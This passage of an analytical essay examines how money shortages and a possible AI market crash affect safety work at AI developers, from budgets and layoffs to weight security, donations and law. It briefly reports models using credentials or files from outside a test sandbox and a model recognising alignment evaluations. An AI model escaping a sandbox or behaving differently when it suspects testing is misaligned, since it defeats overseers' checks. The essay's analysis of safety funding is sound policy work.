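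Compulsory insurance could help with medium-sized accidents, especially if insurers refused to cover careless developers, as they did careless drillers. Insurers would find it harder to tell which developers are careless, because they have long records of oil wells but very little experience of serious AI accidents. The rule would also have to be in place before the crash, because a nearly bankrupt developer can't afford the premium and a government may hesitate to put it out of business, as the Commission hesitated with the railroads.

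The Bhopal disaster suggests that the projects a company has decided to abandon need the closest watching. An AI developer that is closing still has model weights that thieves could copy, just as a chemical plant that is closing still has full tanks, and guarding either is now an expense that brings in no revenue.

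## What happens to safety work at AI companies when money is short

Nobody can yet repeat the studies of airlines and mines for AI developers, because no leading developer has gone bankrupt and hardly any publish what they spend on safety. Outsiders have to judge from staff numbers, compute promised for safety work, test results and departures, all of which can mislead. A company may close a safety team but keep its members doing the same work on other teams, and a researcher may resign for reasons unrelated to the budget.

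### What developers disclose

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute. The most direct figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its own research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not measure total safety effort (IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)).

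If half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill of almost $10 billion went to research and development, safety work would use about $300 million of compute a quarter, or $1.2 billion a year, before salaries.

Anthropic's securities filing has much more about danger than about budgets. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the filing, Anthropic acknowledges that its models increasingly do its safety research, that misaligned models could undermine that work, and that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are may decline.

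Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so long warnings aren't evidence of spending on safety. The State of AI pointed out that candor about the risks would help plaintiffs and short sellers, but if the filing understated them, Anthropic's own head of alignment science would be publicly contradicting it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to look as normal as possible to investors.

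Developers also publish system cards, which describe tests of a new model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that in Anthropic's November 2026 tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, so some of the improvement could come from models recognizing tests.

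Company reports also need outside checking. METR (2026) reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in February and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions.

AI companies' independent safety ratings do not follow their wealth. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, although it was losing money. Meta, which had made a profit of $62 billion the year before, got a D, as did xAI, which was losing money.

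### The layoffs of 2022 and 2023

The technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 are the closest thing to an experiment on this question. Many of the companies that cut staff had trust and safety teams, which deal with abuse and illegal material, and much smaller responsible AI teams, which look for bias and other harms in the companies' own systems.

| Company | Loss of staff in the whole company | Loss in safety-related teams |
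|---|---|---|
| Twitter, October 2022 to May 2023 | About 80% | Trust and safety 30%; trust and safety engineers 80%; ethical AI team, all but one person |
| Microsoft, early 2023 | Just under 5% | Ethics and society team, all of its last seven or so members |
| Google, early 2023 | About 6% | Jigsaw, a unit that studies online threats, about a third |
| Meta, autumn 2022 | 13% | Responsible innovation team of about two dozen, disbanded |

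Only Twitter was in financial trouble. Elon Musk's purchase had left it with about $13 billion of debt, and advertisers were leaving. Australia's online safety regulator later made the company disclose its trust and safety staffing numbers. Twitter had lost 12% of the contractors who reviewed posts every day and 80% of the engineers who built its safety tools. One would expect a company short of money to favor the reviewers, because users notice unreviewed posts sooner than neglected tools. But Musk also wanted less moderation, so money does not fully explain the losses.

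Lists of closed teams make the cuts to safety work look worse than they were, because reporters rarely write about a safety team that keeps its staff. The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020 and seven when the company closed it in March 2023. Two months later, Microsoft said it had 129 people working full time on responsible AI. Losing seven people from about 136 is a cut of 5%, close to the share cut across the whole company.

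Microsoft had just made $73 billion in a year, so it could easily have afforded seven salaries. Platformer obtained a recording in which a manager told the team that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

### Broken promises and departures at rich companies

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to use over four years. The team was to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Both heads of the team resigned that month. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

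The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute grew 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, the 2023 amount would be about 4% of the total by July 2027, and the promised fifth of it would be less than 1%.

OpenAI had plenty of money in this period, since Microsoft had agreed in January 2023 to invest a reported $10 billion. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models must have, the same month. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competition. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week of each other that month.

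More departures followed in the autumn. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, left Anthropic in September, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterwards and called the company's culture broken. OpenAI said that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It also said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and argued that talking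 to METR was part of his job. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but neither side says OpenAI fired them to save money.

These cases are evidence against a simple link between a shortage of money and neglect of safety, because developers cut or delayed safety work while investors were competing to fund them. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes industry insiders who doubt that safety is compatible with the AI race at all. If the race is the main cause of the neglect, a crash that weakened the race could help safety even as budgets shrank.

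OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of chips, and in 2023 more money could not quickly buy them. In an overbuild, chips would be plentiful, but a developer short of money would struggle to pay researchers. Suppose a developer spends $200 million a year on safety researchers and $300 million on their compute. If compute gets 80% cheaper, the same work would cost $260 million, so the developer could cut its safety budget by almost half without doing less safety work. If it instead fired half the researchers, it would save only $100 million in salaries and might lose half the work.

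### Which safety work goes first

A developer short of cash will keep the work that brings in money this year. The table gives a prediction based on who would notice a cut, and when.

| Safety work | Who would notice a cut | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability, and security of customers' data | Customers, within hours or days | Kept |
| Filters against fraud, spam and illegal images | Customers and police, within weeks | Mostly kept |
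| The company's own tests before release | Perhaps regulators, at the next release | Shortened |
| Filters against rare misuse, such as help with biological weapons | Perhaps nobody until an attack | Kept if required, but loosened where they annoy paying customers |
| Access and staff time for outside testers | The testers, at the next release | Cut early |
| Protection of model weights from foreign spies | Nobody until a theft, and perhaps not then | Cut early |
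| Long-term alignment research | Other researchers, after years | Cut first |

The order of cuts is not certain, because some alignment research has commercial value. OpenAI's safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human preferences that made ChatGPT useful. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals may also need a reputation for caution, and could lose its best engineers if it closed the alignment team. Managers would probably keep the alignment research that improves the next product and drop work on problems that only future models will have.

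Some oversight already uses so little staff time that cutting it would save little money. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week and sends only about 50 of them to people.

AI agents could also make safety research cheaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents worked on a safety problem for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of a measured performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents had a score to try to raise, which many safety problems lack. A company that replaced its researchers with agents would also rely on systems whose honesty the researchers were supposed to check.

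Delay may be the most expensive precaution. Voss reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026 after researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the top danger rating for cybersecurity. The company cut off some business customers mid-task. A developer with three months of cash left would find such steps much harder to take, and its safety budget would not show this.

### The model weights of a failing developer

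A failing developer's model weights would be easy to carry off, because a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte portable drive. In a 2024 report, the RAND Corporation, a research organization, counted 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. Guarding against all of them takes specialists who can easily find other jobs. Their shares in a failing company would be worth little, so many would leave while the weights still needed protecting.

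A mass layoff can create many angry former employees and remove the staff who would revoke their access. In March 2023, Twitter discovered that part of its source code had been on a public website, apparently for months. Its executives suspected someone who had left the company the year before, *The New York Times* reported.

Bankruptcy law treats model weights as property to be sold for the creditors' benefit. American courts appoint an ombudsman when a bankrupt company wants to sell customers' personal data in breach of its privacy policy, as one did in 2025 for the genetic testing company 23andMe. No such official checks whether a buyer can keep a dangerous model secure, and a careless American buyer might face no security review.

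A developer can also fail less visibly, by losing most of its staff while keeping its model weights. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the 70 employees of Inflection, a developer that had raised $1.3 billion nine months earlier. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, largely to license Inflection's models. Inflection, now much smaller, kept the weights. This seems to have caused no harm, but Inflection's models were far less capable than those of 2026.

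The owners of a failing company might also publish its models' weights, to win goodwill or attract customers for a new business. Nobody could take them back. Publishing an outdated model would do little harm and would help researchers, but publishing one that can find software vulnerabilities or help design pathogens would undo all the developer's safeguards.

### Charitable money that rises and falls with AI shares

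Much safety research happens outside AI companies, and donations pay for a lot of it. METR, for example, relies on donations and does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. Many large donors made their money in technology. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, has argued since 2024 that a crash in AI shares could halve donors' wealth just when safety groups needed help.

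The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 showed how quickly funding for AI safety work can disappear. FTX's charitable fund had committed more than $160 million, some of it to AI safety. The fund's staff resigned the week of the collapse and warned that many promised grants would probably never be paid.

Anthropic's share offering has made the link much stronger. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of future donations. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, and Anthropic will add up to three shares for each one pledged. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, but their pledges are not legally binding.

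| Anthropic's share price | Value of the fund, employees' pledges and matching shares |
|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $136 billion |
| $87.64 (November 23) | $144 billion |
| About $120 (December 4) | About $198 billion |
| $16.60 (80% below the offer price) | About $27 billion |

The last two rows use the number of shares that Canelakes' figures imply. Even $27 billion would be an enormous sum for AI safety research, which had been receiving well under $1 billion a year from charities. But most of the money may go to other causes, and Anthropic has not said when the fund will start paying out. Most employees cannot sell or give away many of their shares until the spring of 2027, so a crash before then would shrink the donations before any charity could sell the shares.

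The fund would also grow in good times, because Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a baseline, reportedly the offer price. A charity that wants steady income should therefore save heavily during the boom and sell donated shares as soon as it can.

Todd's one consolation is that a crash would probably slow AI down, so donations would be lowest when the danger was less urgent. An overbuild weakens that argument because, as Todd notes, past investment has already determined much of the growth in compute for the next couple of years. Outside researchers could lose their grants within months of a crash while developers were still moving into new data centers and renting surplus chips.

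### Whether a crash is the moment for binding rules

Todd also expects a crash to hurt safety politically. People who had warned about powerful AI would look like alarmists who had believed the hype, and new laws would be harder to pass for some years.

*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion. Remmelt, a campaigner against AI companies, agrees that the public would laugh at talk of powerful AI after a crash, but argues that the companies would be short of money and lobbying power, journalists would turn on them, and people would be angry about the waste. Artists, workers, environmentalists and others could then unite behind restrictions that don't depend on anyone believing in superintelligence. Remmelt thinks campaigners should prepare for a crash now, because waiting for an AI disaster to change people's minds would be more dangerous.

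One person replied to Remmelt that a crash would outrage only investors, who are used to losing bets, and that larger companies would buy the failing developers and people would keep using AI. Remmelt concedes that a crash alone would not stop the companies, and worries that cheap chips would help the remaining researchers invent more efficient designs.

Campaigners made gains during the boom of 2026, which counts against the idea that they need a crash. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes how an industry-backed political fund that had started with more than $100 million received no new donations in the third quarter, while groups favoring AI safety became a major source of campaign money. Voters then backed limits on data centers in November. Some of the safety groups' money came from the boom itself, since Anthropic gave $40 million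 to one group that campaigns for AI safeguards, so a crash would leave both sides with less to spend.

Crashes produce laws, but mostly about the harm they expose. In 2002 Congress passed strict new accounting rules within about five weeks of WorldCom's admission of fraud. After an AI crash, lawmakers would probably start with hidden debts, guarantees and pension losses. Campaigners might get liability for AI products into the same bill, but limits on training dangerous models would be harder to justify to people who had just decided that AI was overrated. Waiting for a crash therefore seems a poor plan for anyone who mainly wants rules about catastrophic risk. Rules passed before a crash would already be law, although a slump could delay their implementation, as one delayed the railroads' switch to automatic couplers.

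### Protected budgets

A company can protect safety work by promising it a share of compute or a fixed amount. A fixed amount becomes trivial as the company grows, as OpenAI's promise shows. A share shrinks when the company cuts its budget. If a developer gives 6% of a $5 billion research budget to safety and then cuts the budget to $2 billion, safety funding falls from $300 million to $120 million. A better rule would guarantee the share or last year's amount, whichever is larger.

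Gan models how a developer should divide its compute. In the model, a developer loses little by committing a constant share to safety research before anyone knows how productive that research will be, unless the research also speeds up capability. Moving extra compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from an assumed 75% to 51%. In an overbuild, there are too few customers to use all the chips, so the developer would give up much less by using them for safety.

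A promise to fund safety compute offers little protection if the managers who made it can cancel it. Anthropic could instead put the money in an independent trust. By the rough estimate above, five years of safety compute would cost $6 billion, less than 5% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company has on hand. Anthropic would have to fund the trust while it was financially healthy, because a bankruptcy court can sometimes reverse gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed.

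### Legal duties

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This duty gives directors a legal defense if they refuse to cut safety, but it does not force them to refuse, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains that a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, whose members he considers better suited to general governance than to AI safety. In a bankruptcy, a buyer could take the models without taking on the trust.

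Laws that apply to every developer are harder to escape. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and follow them. But a developer counts as large only if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, so a collapsing company could fall below the threshold while it still held a dangerous model. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation would do little to deter a company that already owes billions.

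Orders work better than fines against a bankrupt company, because filing for bankruptcy stops a government from collecting most fines but not from enforcing safety rules. A law could therefore require any company that holds the weights of a very capable model to keep them secure, whatever its revenue.

### Wind-down plans

Since the 2008 financial crisis, large American banks have had to file plans for winding down in an orderly way if they fail. A similar plan for an AI developer could name who would take over the model weights, set the security standard a buyer must meet, and require the deletion of every other copy. It could also set aside a year's pay for the security staff. For 50 people at $1 million each, that would be $50 million, a small amount for a company that spends billions on compute.

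Creditors might object that the money belonged to them, but the law gives some support for spending it on safety. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the trustee of a bankrupt waste oil company had abandoned contaminated sites and ended the security measures that kept out intruders and prevented fires. The US Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a law that protects the public from an identified hazard. No court has decided whether this rule could apply to model weights, and it could apply only if a legislature had first passed a law that treated them as a hazard.
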